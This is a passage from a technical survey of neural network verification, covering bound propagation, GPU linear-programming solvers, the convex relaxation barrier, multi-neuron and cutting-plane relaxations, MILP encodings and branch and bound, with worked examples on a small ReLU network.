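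To see how, take the small network with the extra neuron from the previous section, h3 = max(0, y − 2.5), which always outputs 0. Let the output be o = h3 − y/6, where y reaches the output through a shortcut connection. The true maximum of o is then 0. The upper bound on the third neuron's pre-activation is 0.5 for any choice of slopes, but the lower bound is −2.5 plus the lower bound on y, which depends on the slopes.

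Slopes of 1/2 in the first layer give y ≥ −1, so l = −3.5. The triangle's upper inequality becomes h3 ≤ (y + 1)/8, which gives o ≤ 1/8 − y/24. In the LP, y ≥ 0 follows from the constraints h1 ≥ 0 and h2 ≥ 0, whereas the backward pass has only y ≥ x1.

Setting the slopes to 0 gives y ≥ 0, so l = −2.5. The upper inequality becomes h3 ≤ y/6, which gives o ≤ y/6 − y/6 = 0.

| Method | l for the third neuron | Upper bound on o |
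|---|---|---|
| Backward pass, slopes 1/2 | −3.5 | 0.167 |
| LP with the same l | −3.5 | 0.125 |
| Backward pass, slopes 0 | −2.5 | 0 |

The LP gives a tighter bound than the backward pass when both use the loose interval, but a looser one when the backward pass can improve the interval. Xu and colleagues observed the same pattern on a real network. The α-CROWN bound started well below the LP's and overtook it during 200 optimisation steps. When they rebuilt the LP with the improved intervals, its bound was again slightly tighter than α-CROWN's.

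The comparison depends on where the LP's intervals come from. Most LP-based verifiers at the time took them from unoptimised backward passes or interval arithmetic, because solving two LPs per neuron was too slow. If every l and u also comes from an LP, as in Salman and colleagues' experiments, the intervals are already as tight as the triangle relaxation allows, and α-CROWN can at best match the LP's result.

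### Measured speed and tightness

Xu and colleagues estimate that optimising the slopes on a GPU, a processor that does thousands of simple calculations in parallel, is ten to a hundred times faster than solving an LP. They tested this inside a complete verifier that splits neurons into on and off cases, using networks that classify CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs. Each run had a one-hour time limit. All three verifiers below used the same basic rule for choosing which neuron to split, so they differ mainly in how they compute bounds.

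| Source of the bounds | Easy properties: mean time | Easy properties: mean cases | Deep network: mean time | Deep network: timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LP solver | 522.5 s | 585 | 2,855 s | 54.0% |
| Lagrangian decomposition | 15.7 s | 1,371 | 230 s | 4.4% |
| Optimised slopes | 11.9 s | 2,589 | 82 s | 1.6% |

On the easy properties, none of the three ran out of time. The verifier with optimised slopes went through more than four times as many cases as the LP-based one and still finished 44 times faster. It needed about 5 milliseconds per case, against 0.9 seconds for the LP-based one. Some of this advantage comes from the hardware. Every method had one CPU and one GPU, but the LP solver could not use the GPU, while the slope optimisation handled hundreds of cases on it at once.

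Lagrangian decomposition, the middle row of the table, also improves a dual bound step by step. It splits the network into one small problem per layer. Neighbouring problems have separate copies of the neurons they share, and multipliers penalise any disagreement between the copies. *Lagrangian Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, De Palma and colleagues, 2020) obtained bounds comparable to those of off-the-shelf LP solvers in a fraction of the time. Stopping the algorithm at any point still gives a valid bound. *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (2021) explains that a single backward pass, by comparison, evaluates the dual at just one point, which is usually not the best one.

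How much a fixed slope loosens the bound depends on the network. Wong and Kolter solved the LP exactly for an MNIST network they had trained using their fixed-slope bound, and found that the LP optimum and the bound were extremely close. Few of that network's neurons were unstable, so few slopes mattered. The difference was much larger on networks with random weights.

Backward passes have become the standard way to bound large networks. Chiu and colleagues write that these methods scale to millions of neurons. In *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) describe how a current verifier applies them to any function made of simple steps that each have a linear upper and lower bound. This includes transformers, as well as a neural controller combined with a model of the machine it steers. The verifier can bound tens of thousands of subregions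 of the input at once on one GPU.

### LP solvers that run on GPUs

The speed advantage over LPs comes partly from the fact that traditional LP solvers are a poor match for GPUs. In *An Overview of GPU-based First-Order Methods for Linear Programming and Extensions*, Lu and Yang (2025) explain that the simplex method has to run its steps in sequence, because each depends on the one before, while interior-point methods have to factorise a large sparse matrix at each step. On 383 benchmark problems, they found that the GPU speedup for multiplying a sparse matrix by a vector grew with problem size. The gains for one common type of factorisation were much smaller and varied from problem to problem, and another type showed little or no gain on average.

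PDLP, a solver from 2021, therefore relies on matrix-vector products alone. It uses the primal-dual hybrid gradient method, which improves a candidate solution x and a list of multipliers p in turn. For an LP that minimises c·x subject to Ax ≥ b and bounds on each variable, one round looks like this:

1. Move x to x − τ(c − Aᵀp), where τ is a step size, and bring any variable that has left its bounds back to the nearest bound.
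2. Extrapolate from the old x through the new one, to the point x′ = 2x_new − x_old.
3. Move p to p + σ(b − Ax′), where σ is another step size, and replace negative multipliers by zero.

The third step raises the multiplier of any constraint that x′ violates, which pushes x towards satisfying it in the next round. Each round takes little compute, but the method may need many rounds, and it approaches the solution gradually instead of ending at a corner of the polytope.

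Later solvers mainly reduce the number of rounds and the time each one takes. *cuPDLPx* (Lu, Peng and Yang, 2025) averages each new point with the starting point, giving the starting point less weight as the rounds go on, and restarts from the current point when progress meets certain conditions. Together with careful GPU programming, these changes make it 7.1 to 8.4 times faster than an earlier GPU version of PDLP on one standard set of LPs and 9.9 to 11.5 times faster on another.

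Verifiers also need to detect when an LP is infeasible, meaning that no point satisfies all its constraints. If the LP is infeasible when one neuron is assumed on and another off, no input produces that combination, and the verifier can discard the case. Lu and Tang (2026) report in *H-PDLP* that GPU solvers of this type have had trouble detecting infeasibility reliably. Their own solver works on an enlarged system of equations whose useful solutions contain either an optimum of the LP or a checkable certificate that it is infeasible or unbounded. They also report that versions of PDLP with GPU support are now part of several general-purpose solvers, including Gurobi, HiGHS and NVIDIA's cuOpt.

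Most of these solvers are designed to solve one huge LP quickly, whereas a verifier usually has thousands of moderately sized ones. In *Batched First-Order Methods for Parallel LP Solving in MIP*, Blin, Gualandi and colleagues (2026) built a solver for many LPs at once and tested it on neural network verification problems. If many LPs share a constraint matrix A, one can store their candidate solutions as the columns of a matrix and update them all with one multiplication. In one of their timing tests, multiplying by 512 columns took no longer than multiplying by 32.

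Computing l and u for the neurons of one layer fits this pattern well, because the LPs have the same constraints and differ only in their objectives. Blin and colleagues minimised and maximised every variable in each verification problem, and their GPU solver was on average 25.7 times faster than Gurobi's simplex method. However, Gurobi solved its LPs one after another on a CPU. They estimate that about 26 processor cores would match the GPU if the work divided perfectly among them, which it did not in their other experiments.

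A solver of this kind stops when its answer is approximately right, but a verifier needs bounds that are certainly valid. Blin and colleagues tightened the tolerance on the dual constraints to 10⁻⁸, loosened every computed bound by a small margin and ignored improvements below 10⁻⁴. A stricter alternative is to use weak duality. Because all the variables in a verification LP have finite bounds, a bound calculated directly from any multipliers with the right signs is valid, apart from rounding errors. Wong and Kolter's backward pass calculates bounds this way, using multipliers it finds in a single sweep.

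Blin and colleagues did not compare their solver with α-CROWN, so it remains unclear whether batches of LPs can compete with backward passes on verification problems. In *B3-PWL*, Guan, Luo and colleagues (2026) give two reasons why the fastest network verifiers avoid solving an LP for every case. A network's layers make backward passes possible, and a verifier only needs to know whether the margin is positive, so a loose bound is often enough. They study other optimisation problems with piecewise-linear functions, such as scheduling power plants, where the exact optimum matters and there are no layers to pass bounds through. Their method solves batches of LPs on a GPU throughout the search, and was about nine times faster than cuOpt on 43 test problems.

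## How loose the bounds are, and what joint constraints recover

Even when a verifier solves the triangle LP exactly, the bound may be far from the network's true margin. On the small network, for example, the LP's upper bound on y is 3, but the true maximum is 2. Until 2019 it was unclear how loose the LP's bounds were on real networks, because solving the LP exactly, with LP bounds for every hidden neuron, took too long.

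### Solving the triangle LP exactly

Salman and colleagues did it anyway. They solved around 100 million LPs on their cluster, which took more than 22 years of processor time. They compared three uses of the triangle relaxation:

- Wong and Kolter's backward pass with fixed slopes, for the hidden neurons and the margin
- the same backward pass for the hidden neurons, and an LP solver for the margin
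- an LP solver for every hidden neuron and for the margin, which gives the best bound possible when each ReLU has its own relaxation

In one experiment they bounded the robust error of MNIST networks, meaning the share of test images that the network misclassifies or that have an adversarial example within ε. Every counterexample raises the lower bound on this share, and every proof of robustness reduces the upper bound. For comparison they ran Tjeng and colleagues' exact method, which solves a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), an LP in which some variables must be whole numbers. The solver had a time limit of one hour. An image stayed undecided if the solver ran out of time, so the method sometimes gives a range instead of a single number.

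The networks below have two hidden layers of 100 neurons each.

| Training | ε | Error without perturbation | Error found by PGD | True robust error, from the MILP | Upper bound, exact LP | Upper bound, fixed slopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.02 | 2.05% | 10.06% | 10.16–13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% |
| Normal | 0.05 | 2.05% | 53.37% | 53.37–94.04% | 97.95% | 99.39% |
| On PGD attacks | 0.03 | 1.53% | 4.17% | 4.18–5.78% | 10.04% | 13.40% |
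| On PGD attacks | 0.1 | 3.33% | 15.86% | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| On the LP's dual | 0.1 | 4.09% | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |
| On the LP's dual | 0.3 | 39.22% | 57.29% | 59.85% | 60.17% | 66.85% |

For the network trained on PGD attacks at ε = 0.1, the true robust error is at most 34.37%, but the LP guarantees only that it is at most 61.59%. The network is therefore robust on at least 27% of the test images where the LP can't prove it. Solving the LPs exactly instead of using fixed slopes improved the guarantee by less than ten percentage points, which is a small gain for so much computation.

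The LP bound is harder to judge for the normally trained network at ε = 0.05, because the MILP solver timed out so often that the true error could be anywhere from 53% to 94%. Most of the LP's 97.95% might therefore be real vulnerability to attack.

The LP's bounds are much tighter for networks trained on its dual. At ε = 0.1, the bound is less than three points above the true error, because training has pushed the network towards weights for which the relaxation is tight. At ε = 0.3, the LP is almost exact, but the network misclassifies 39% of the images even when they are unaltered.

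Salman and colleagues also searched for the largest radius at which each method could prove robustness, and compared it with the smallest radius at which PGD found an adversarial example. On MNIST, PGD's radius was 1.5 to 5 times the proved one for networks trained normally or on adversarial examples, and less than 1.5 times for networks trained on the LP's dual. On CIFAR-10, it was 1.5 to 2 times the proved one for all the networks. These ratios come from only ten images per dataset, and a weak attack would inflate them. But in the table, PGD's results are within about three points of the MILP's wherever the MILP settled every image, so weakness in the attack probably explains only a small part of the gap.

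### Why the dual has the same limit

One might hope to do better by applying duality to the original problem, with the exact equation h = max(0, z) for each neuron, and never introducing triangles. The small network shows why this fails. Since max(0, z) = z/2 + |z|/2 and z1 + z2 = 2·x1, its output is

y = x1 + |z1|/2 + |z2|/2.

A dual method of this kind assigns a multiplier to each equation that connects one layer to the next. It then optimises over each neuron separately, letting z take any value between l and u. With the best multipliers, the three terms above become three separate problems. The maximum of x1 is 1, and each of the other two terms also has a maximum of 1, at z = 2 or z = −2. The bound is therefore 3, the same as before, even though the calculation treated every ReLU exactly.

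The same thing happens in any ReLU network. Once the neurons are separate, each small problem optimises a linear function of z and h over the graph of one ReLU. A linear function has the same minimum over a set as over the smallest convex set that contains it, which for a ReLU is the triangle. Salman and colleagues prove that the best single-neuron relaxation, its dual and the dual of the exact problem all have the same value. They call this shared limit the convex relaxation barrier. Their theorem also covers sigmoid and tanh activations and non-overlapping max pooling.

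They suggest three causes of the looseness:

- The relaxation has to hold for the whole box of pre-activations between l and u, including combinations that the network cannot produce.
- Loose bounds in early layers make the bounds in later layers looser.
- Every unstable neuron adds some error of its own.

In the small network, l and u are exact, so no error accumulates between layers. Splitting the unstable neurons into on and off cases would remove the error at those neurons. Another option is to leave them unsplit and exclude some of the impossible combinations.

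### A joint constraint on the small network

On the diamond of pairs (z1, z2) that the network can produce, |z1| + |z2| is never more than 2. Putting this into the formula for y gives

h1 + h2 ≤ x1 + 1.

This inequality holds for every real input, but the triangle LP doesn't include it. The LP's optimum, x1 = 1 and h1 = h2 = 1.5, violates it because it would require 3 ≤ 2. Adding the inequality lowers the LP's maximum from 3 to the true value of 2, since x1 is at most 1. The margin is then at least 0.5, so a single LP proves the property without splitting anything.

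Because x1 = (z1 + z2)/2, we can write the constraint as h1 + h2 ≤ (z1 + z2)/2 + 1. Adding the two triangle inequalities gives only the weaker bound h1 + h2 ≤ (z1 + z2)/2 + 2. The stronger bound fails on the full box, since at z1 = z2 = 2 it would require 4 ≤ 3. Considering two ReLUs together therefore gains nothing if we know only the box. A verifier must first determine how their pre-activations vary together. Here it is enough to bound both z1 + z2 = 2·x1 and z1 − z2 = 2·x2 between −2 and 2, which cuts the box down to the diamond.

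### Groups of neurons in one layer

A multi-neuron relaxation finds such inequalities automatically. The first was k-ReLU (2019), which takes up to k unstable neurons of a layer at a time and works roughly as follows:

1. Bound the group's pre-activations with linear inequalities, including some that involve several of them at once.
2. Divide the resulting region into the on/off combinations of the group, of which there are at most 2^k. Within each one, every output is a linear function of its pre-activation.
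3. Find the smallest convex set that contains all the pieces, and add the inequalities that describe it to the LP.

In the small network, the diamond divides into four triangles that meet at the origin. Checking the joint constraint at their corners is enough. It becomes 2 ≤ 2 at (2, 0) and (0, 2), 0 ≤ 0 at (−2, 0) and (0, −2), and 0 ≤ 1 at the origin. It therefore holds on every piece and on the smallest convex set containing them.

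The work grows quickly with k. Each extra neuron can double the number of pieces, and it adds two dimensions to the convex set's space. A layer with 100 unstable neurons also has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples to choose from. PRIMA (2022) approximates the convex set instead of computing it exactly. Mao and colleagues report that multi-neuron relaxations have been more precise than single-neuron ones in practice, but take much more computation to solve.

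They also point out that k-ReLU relates unstable neurons only to one another and to their own pre-activations. So if a layer has just one unstable neuron, k-ReLU gives the ordinary triangle relaxation for every k, even when stable neurons in the layer carry information that would tighten it.

### One neuron and all its inputs

Relaxing one ReLU at a time as a function of its separate inputs, instead of their weighted sum z, can recover some of this information. The first neuron, h1 = max(0, x1 + x2), satisfies h1 ≤ x1 + 1 because x2 is at most 1 and x1 + 1 is never negative. Similarly, h1 ≤ x2 + 1. The triangle's inequality h1 ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 1 is the average of these two bounds, so the two together are tighter. The other neuron satisfies h2 = max(0, x1 − x2) ≤ 1 − x2. Adding h1 ≤ 1 + x2 and h2 ≤ 1 − x2 gives y ≤ 2, which is again exact.

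De Palma, Behl and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling the Convex Barrier with Sparse Dual Algorithms*, work with a general version of these inequalities that Anderson and colleagues introduced. Let z be the sum of the terms w_i·x_i plus a constant b, and let m_i and M_i be the smallest and largest values of the term w_i·x_i. Add a variable δ between 0 and 1, which is 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off. Then for any set I of inputs,

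h ≤ Σ_{i in I} (w_i·x_i − (1 − δ)·m_i) + δ·(b + Σ_{i not in I} M_i).

If the neuron is on, the right-hand side is z with some terms replaced by their largest values, so it is at least h. If the neuron is off, h is 0 and the right-hand side is a sum of nonnegative terms w_i·x_i − m_i, so it is again at least h.

There is one inequality for every subset I of a neuron's inputs. A neuron connected to all 784 pixels of an MNIST image has 2^784 of them, or about 10^236, which is too many for any solver to store. A solver can instead start without them and search for one that its current solution violates. Each input contributes w_i·x_i − (1 − δ)·m_i to the right-hand side if it is in I, and δ·M_i if it is not. Choosing the smaller contribution for each input gives the tightest inequality at the current solution, and takes only one pass through the inputs.

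At the triangle LP's optimum for the small network, x1 = 1, x2 = 0 and h1 = 1.5, with δ = 0.75:

| Input | Contribution if in I | Contribution if not in I | Smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| x2 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The tightest right-hand side is therefore 1, which h1 = 1.5 violates. The corresponding set contains only x2, so the inequality simplifies to h1 ≤ x2 + 1. The same procedure for the other neuron gives h2 ≤ 1 − x2. Adding both inequalities to the LP and solving it again gives an optimal value of 2.

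Such an inequality is called a cutting plane, because it cuts off the LP's current solution without removing any point that the network can produce. In a larger network the solver repeats the procedure, but re-solving a big LP after each round of cuts is slow, so De Palma and colleagues wrote two GPU solvers for the dual problem. Both can stop at any time and still return a valid bound.

One, Active Set, starts with the multipliers of the triangle LP and improves them by gradient steps. It periodically finds the most violated inequalities, gives each its own multiplier and continues. In the main experiments it added at most seven inequalities per neuron. The other, Saddle Point, searches a possibly smaller set of multipliers without its memory use growing with the number of steps.

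They tested the solvers on a normally trained CIFAR-10 network, using 2,567 images and ε = 1.125/255. As a baseline, they used Gurobi to solve the triangle LP, then added the most violated inequality for each neuron and solved it again. After 600 steps, Active Set's bounds were better on average than Gurobi's and took about a twentieth of the time. Active Set also produced better bounds in less time on a CPU, so the GPU doesn't account for the whole advantage.

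On a network with two hidden layers of 7,000 neurons, though, memory limited Active Set to one extra inequality per neuron, and its bounds were looser on average than Gurobi's. Saddle Point gave tighter bounds than Gurobi on this network in a fraction of the time.

The new inequalities also do not make the triangle constraints redundant. They are derived by assuming that a neuron's inputs fill a box, which is true in the first layer but usually false in later layers. The verifier may have tighter bounds l and u for the neuron than that box implies. The original formulation did not use these tighter bounds, and De Palma and colleagues give an example in which it is looser than the triangle LP. Their version keeps both sets of constraints.

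### Cutting planes in a backward pass

A backward pass can use cutting planes too. GCP-CROWN (2022) does this by giving each cut a multiplier. On the small network, take the cut h1 + h2 − (z1 + z2)/2 − 1 ≤ 0. To bound y from above, we look for a lower bound on −y. The left-hand side of the cut is never positive, so adding it to −y, with any multiplier β ≥ 0, can only lower the value:

−y ≥ −h1 − h2 + β·(h1 + h2 − (z1 + z2)/2 − 1).

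With β = 1, the terms in h1 and h2 cancel, leaving −(z1 + z2)/2 − 1 = −x1 − 1. This is at least −2, so y is at most 2. In a large network, the verifier adjusts β and the slopes together by gradient steps.

This works for any linear inequality, including one that ties together neurons in different layers, but good ones are hard to find. GCP-CROWN takes them from a MILP solver, which generates cuts as part of its search. A valid cut is useful even if the solver never finishes. But running the solver on a large network can be slow, which Shmuel and Katz mention as a limit on how far the approach scales.

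### Joint constraints for only a few neurons

Shmuel and Katz save computation by choosing just two or three neurons. Their method, which they built into the verifier Marabou, begins with the linear bounds of DeepPoly and then repeats these steps up to ten times:

1. Score the unstable neurons with a rule adapted from those that verifiers use to decide which neuron to split. Select the layer with the highest total score, and the two or three best neurons in it.
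2. Write down inequalities that bound sums and differences of these neurons' relaxation errors, meaning the amounts by which their outputs differ from a linear function of z. There are 4 sign patterns for two neurons and 20 for three.
3. Tighten the constant in each inequality by gradient steps, once for each on/off combination of the selected neurons, and keep the weakest result so that the inequality holds in every case.
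4. Recompute the bounds on the network's neurons with LPs that include the new inequalities.

A slightly tighter bound can be enough to complete a proof. In one worked example, DeepPoly gives a lower bound of −0.15 on an output that has to be positive. Adding eight joint inequalities for two neurons raises the bound to 0.1, which proves that the output is positive.

The method was tested on 344 robustness questions about small MNIST networks, with a limit of just under four hours per question. Robustness here means that the scores cannot change by more than a set amount, rather than that the class cannot change. All three versions of Marabou used DeepPoly after the first split, so they differ only in how they compute the initial bounds.

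| Activations (and layer sizes) | Questions | Solved with DeepPoly alone | Solved with joint constraints for a few neurons | Solved with joint constraints for nearly all neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky ReLU (5 × 100) | 100 | 97 | 100 | 40 |
| Leaky ReLU (8 × 100) | 100 | 33 | 98 | 0 |
| Leaky ReLU (14 × 28) | 36 | 26 | 29 | 0 |
| ReLU, sign and max | 36 | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| ReLU, products and softmax | 36 | 10 | 29 | 36 |
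| Leaky ReLU and sigmoid | 36 | 18 | 27 | 18 |
| All | 344 | 202 | 301 | 94 |

(A leaky ReLU multiplies negative numbers by a small constant instead of turning them into zero.)

Most of the gain comes from the network with eight layers of 100 neurons, where joint constraints for a few neurons nearly tripled the number of solved questions. DeepPoly alone was faster on many easy questions, because it was enough to solve them. The mean time per solved question fell from 751 to 619 seconds, but each version's mean covers only the questions it solved, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

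The version with joint constraints for nearly all neurons usually ran out of time, although it was the only one to solve every question about the softmax network. Shmuel and Katz wrote it as a stand-in for full multi-neuron methods, and it groups neurons by their position in the layer, so its poor results don't measure the performance of k-ReLU or PRIMA. Still, other evidence supports using joint constraints sparingly. Mao and colleagues cite a finding by Ferrari and colleagues that multi-neuron relaxations worked best overall when a verifier applied them before it started splitting.

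### Functions that the triangle cannot bound exactly

Different networks can compute the same function, so one way around the barrier might be to choose a network whose triangle bounds are exact. In *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) study which functions can be computed by a network whose triangle bounds are exact on every box of inputs.

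For functions of a single input, tighter relaxations can give exact bounds for more functions. For example, a network can compute |x| as max(0, x) + max(0, −x), which has a true maximum of 1 for x between −1 and 1. Interval bounds give 1 + 1 = 2, and by an earlier theorem, no other ReLU network for |x| would make them exact on every interval. The triangle relaxation bounds the two terms above by (x + 1)/2 and (1 − x)/2, which add up to 1. Baader and colleagues prove that triangle bounds can be exact for every convex piecewise linear function of one input. Multi-neuron bounds can be exact for every continuous piecewise linear function, using a network with a single hidden layer.

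With two inputs, the triangle fails on one of the simplest functions there is, the maximum of two numbers. A network can compute it as max(x1, x2) = x2 + max(0, x1 − x2). If both inputs lie between 0 and 1, the ReLU's pre-activation lies between −1 and 1, so the triangle gives

max(x1, x2) ≤ x2 + (x1 − x2 + 1)/2 = (x1 + x2 + 1)/2,

which reaches 1.5 when both inputs are 1. The true maximum is 1.

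Baader and colleagues prove that no finite ReLU network for this function avoids the problem, however large or cleverly built. Their argument has four steps:

1. A finite network has only finitely many places where its ReLUs switch. Somewhere on the line x1 = x2 there is therefore a point with a small box around it in which every ReLU either never switches or switches exactly on that line.
2. In this box, all the unstable ReLUs depend on the sign of x1 − x2 alone. One can merge them, layer by layer, into a single ReLU without making the triangle bounds any looser.
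3. The merged network must have the form b + w1·x1 + w2·x2 + α·max(0, x1 − x2). The only such network that computes the maximum is x2 + max(0, x1 − x2).
4. After shifting and rescaling the box, this is the network above, whose bound is 1.5 instead of 1.

This is surprising because the right answer is trivial to find by other means. If two numbers range over a box, the largest value their maximum can take is the larger of their upper limits. The triangle relaxation no longer gives this bound once a network builds the maximum from ReLUs.

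Considering the inputs separately gives the exact bound. On the unit square, max(0, x1 − x2) ≤ 1 − x2, and adding x2 to both sides gives max(0, x1 − x2) + x2 ≤ 1. k-ReLU cannot obtain this bound because the network has only one unstable neuron. Mao and colleagues show that a multi-neuron relaxation can obtain it by also taking stable neurons into account. By nesting the construction, they extend the result to the maximum of any number of inputs.

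### Why joint constraints are not enough either

Given enough computation, joint constraints make the bounds exact for any network with one hidden layer. The output of such a network is a linear function of the hidden layer, so its extremes over the layer's reachable values are the same as over the smallest convex set containing them. Mao and colleagues prove that with two or more hidden layers, the bounds are not always exact, even with the tightest possible layer-by-layer relaxation, which finds the smallest convex set for all of a layer's neurons together. k-ReLU and PRIMA are looser versions of this relaxation.

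Their example has two inputs between −1 and 1. The first hidden layer computes

- v1 = max(0, −x1 − 1.5·x2 − 0.5)
- v2 = max(0, −x1 + 1.5·x2 − 0.5)

and the rest of the network computes f = |v1 − 1| + |v2 − 1|, using two ReLUs for each absolute value.

The two pre-activations add up to −2·x1 − 1, which is at most 1. So if v1 and v2 are both positive, v1 + v2 is at most 1. If one of them is zero, the other can be as large as 2. The reachable pairs therefore fill a triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and two line segments along the axes, from (1, 0) to (2, 0) and from (0, 1) to (0, 2).

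On the triangle, f = 2 − v1 − v2, which is at least 1. On each spike, one of the absolute values is exactly 1, so f is again at least 1. The true minimum is 1.

The smallest convex set around this shape contains the midpoint of the two tips, (1, 1), where f = 0. No input produces that pair, but a layer-by-layer relaxation must allow it. The constraints for later layers can't remove it, because they must be valid for every pair the first layer's relaxation allows. The lower bound on f is therefore at most 0.

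The small network from the earlier sections doesn't have this problem, because the pairs (h1, h2) it can produce fill the triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2), which is already convex.

Mao and colleagues prove that the computed range can be arbitrarily many times wider than the true range. Rescaling the output weights cannot explain this, because it widens both ranges by the same factor. They also prove that the error can be arbitrarily large for any input region, but this means little by itself. Multiplying the example's output weights by 1,000 turns an error of 1 into an error of 1,000, but it also makes the true outputs 1,000 times larger.

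Constraints that span several layers, like those in GCP-CROWN, do not remove the limit. Suppose a relaxation finds the smallest convex set for every block of consecutive layers that makes up 90% of the network's depth. We can separate the two halves of the example above with many layers that only copy their inputs. No block is then long enough to connect the halves, so the relaxation again allows the impossible pair (1, 1). The same argument works for any fraction below 100%. A block that covers the entire network would give exact bounds, but finding its smallest convex set is as hard as the original problem. Mao and colleagues conclude that the single-neuron barrier applies to convex relaxations in general. They have formalised their proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

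These worst-case theorems prove that every relaxation performs badly on some networks, but not that trained networks resemble those networks. The evidence about trained networks comes from experiments such as those of Salman and colleagues, who tested only single-neuron relaxations.

### Two ways to make the bounds exact

Mao and colleagues describe two ways to get exact answers from the ideal layer-by-layer relaxation. One is to change the network without changing what it computes. In the example, f ranges over exactly [1, 2]. Add a final stage that computes

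1 + max(0, f − 1) − max(0, f − 2).

This leaves every value between 1 and 2 unchanged. The two new ReLUs have pre-activations that always differ by 1, so their outputs differ by at least 0 and at most 1. These linear inequalities involve both neurons, so the joint relaxation includes them. They force the final output into [1, 2], however loose the bounds on f are. The same construction works for any network, with the true minimum and maximum in place of 1 and 2.

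This is circular as a verification method, because building the extra stage requires knowing the exact range. Its value is theoretical. It shows that every continuous piecewise linear function, with any number of inputs, has some network that joint constraints can bound exactly. Baader and colleagues' theorem shows that the triangle cannot do this even for the maximum of two numbers. Mao and colleagues suggest that training networks with multi-neuron relaxations might therefore work better than with single-neuron ones, but they have not tried it.

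The other way is to divide the inputs into convex regions, chosen so that the values in every layer also form a convex set. The relaxation then adds no impossible points in any region. The example needs only three:

- Where both first-layer pre-activations are at most 1, the pairs (v1, v2) fill the triangle, and f ranges from 1 to 2.
- Where the first pre-activation is at least 1, the pairs lie on one spike, and f again ranges from 1 to 2.
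- Where the second is at least 1, the same is true of the other spike.

The smallest of the three lower bounds is 1, which is exact. The neurons v1 and v2 are still unstable in the region that produces the triangle. Splitting until every ReLU is fixed as on or off would take six regions.

The saving can be much larger. For a network that computes the maximum of d inputs, Mao and colleagues show that a single-neuron relaxation needs 2^(d−1) cases to guarantee exact bounds, or about a million for 21 inputs, whereas the ideal joint relaxation needs one. However, a robustness proof often doesn't require the exact range and can stop much earlier with either relaxation. Finding good convex regions and computing the smallest convex set for a wide layer can also be very slow, and Mao and colleagues leave a practical algorithm to future work.

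## Exact verification: integer variables and branching

Each ReLU is either on or off, and an LP cannot encode this choice because its feasible set is convex. Exact verifiers therefore handle the choice with a search outside the LP, and use LPs or faster bounds to discard most on-off combinations without examining each one.

### A 0-1 variable for each ReLU

One way to express the choice is to add a variable a that has to be 0 or 1, which turns the LP into a MILP. Tjeng and colleagues encode an unstable ReLU with bounds l and u as follows:

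- h ≥ 0
- h ≥ z
- h ≤ z − l(1 − a)
- h ≤ u·a
- a = 0 or a = 1

If a = 1, the inequality h ≤ z − l(1 − a) becomes h ≤ z. Since h ≥ z and h ≥ 0, it follows that h = z and z ≥ 0. If a = 0, the inequality h ≤ u·a becomes h ≤ 0. The same two constraints then give h = 0 and z ≤ 0. The encoding therefore allows exactly the points on the ReLU's graph. Stable neurons do not need the variable a.

If a can take any value between 0 and 1, the limit u·a rises as a grows and the limit z − l(1 − a) falls, so h can be largest where they meet. They meet at a = (z − l)/(u − l), where h = u(z − l)/(u − l). This is the upper side of the triangle, so dropping the whole-number requirement gives back the triangle LP. At that LP's optimum for the small network, both neurons have a = 0.75, which is between off (0) and on (1).

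The encoding is exact for any valid l and u, but loose bounds weaken its relaxation. If we replace the bounds [−2, 2] in the small network with [−10, 10], the upper inequality becomes h ≤ z/2 + 5, and the relaxation's upper bound on y rises from 3 to 11. A solver would still reach the right answer, but it would have to rely more on splitting into cases.

*Partition-based formulations for mixed-integer optimization of trained ReLU neural networks* (2021) calls this the big-M formulation and notes that it is not the tightest possible. Adding inequalities that involve a neuron's individual inputs, such as De Palma and colleagues' cutting planes, can tighten it.

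### Why no method is fast on every network

LPs can be solved in polynomial time, but MILPs are NP-hard in general, and ReLU networks are expressive enough to make verification NP-hard too. Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that deciding whether some permitted input produces an output in a given range is NP-complete. The problem is in NP because a counterexample can be checked quickly by running the network on it. To show that it is as hard as any other problem in NP, they translated 3-SAT into it. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list, where each clause has a form such as "p or q or not r".

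The translation uses one network input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false:

1. "Not r" becomes 1 − r.
2. A clause with the three terms q1, q2 and q3 becomes 1 − max(0, 1 − q1 − q2 − q3). This equals 1 if at least one term is 1, and 0 if all three are 0.
3. The network adds up the values of its n clauses. The sum reaches n only if the input satisfies every clause.

The inputs are real numbers between 0 and 1, so the network also has to exclude values such as 0.5. It can do this with the function x − max(0, 2x − 1), which is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. Katz and colleagues instead require max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε) to lie between 0 and a small ε. This condition allows 0.5, where the expression is zero, but replacing the condition repairs the proof. If a verifier proves that no permitted input reaches a sum of n, the formula is unsatisfiable.

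Unless P = NP, no exact verifier runs in polynomial time on every network. This is a worst-case result, and trained networks may not be among the hard ones. For example, a network with only ten unstable neurons needs at most 2^10 = 1,024 LPs, however large it is.

Networks built from 3-SAT formulas are not always hard to verify either. One benchmark in the 2026 neural network verification competition has 100 such networks, made from random formulas with up to 100 variables. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that four tools solved all 100. None of the four solved every problem about ordinary image classifiers.

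### Branch and bound on the small network

Branch and bound starts by bounding a relaxation of the whole problem. If that bound proves the property, the verifier is finished. Otherwise, it picks an unstable neuron, creates one case with z ≤ 0 and another with z ≥ 0, and bounds each separately. It keeps splitting the cases it cannot yet prove, and stops if it finds a real counterexample.

For the small network, the triangle LP gives y ≤ 3, which does not prove that y ≤ 2.5. Splitting on z1 gives two cases:

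- If z1 ≤ 0, then h1 = 0 and y = h2, which is at most 2.
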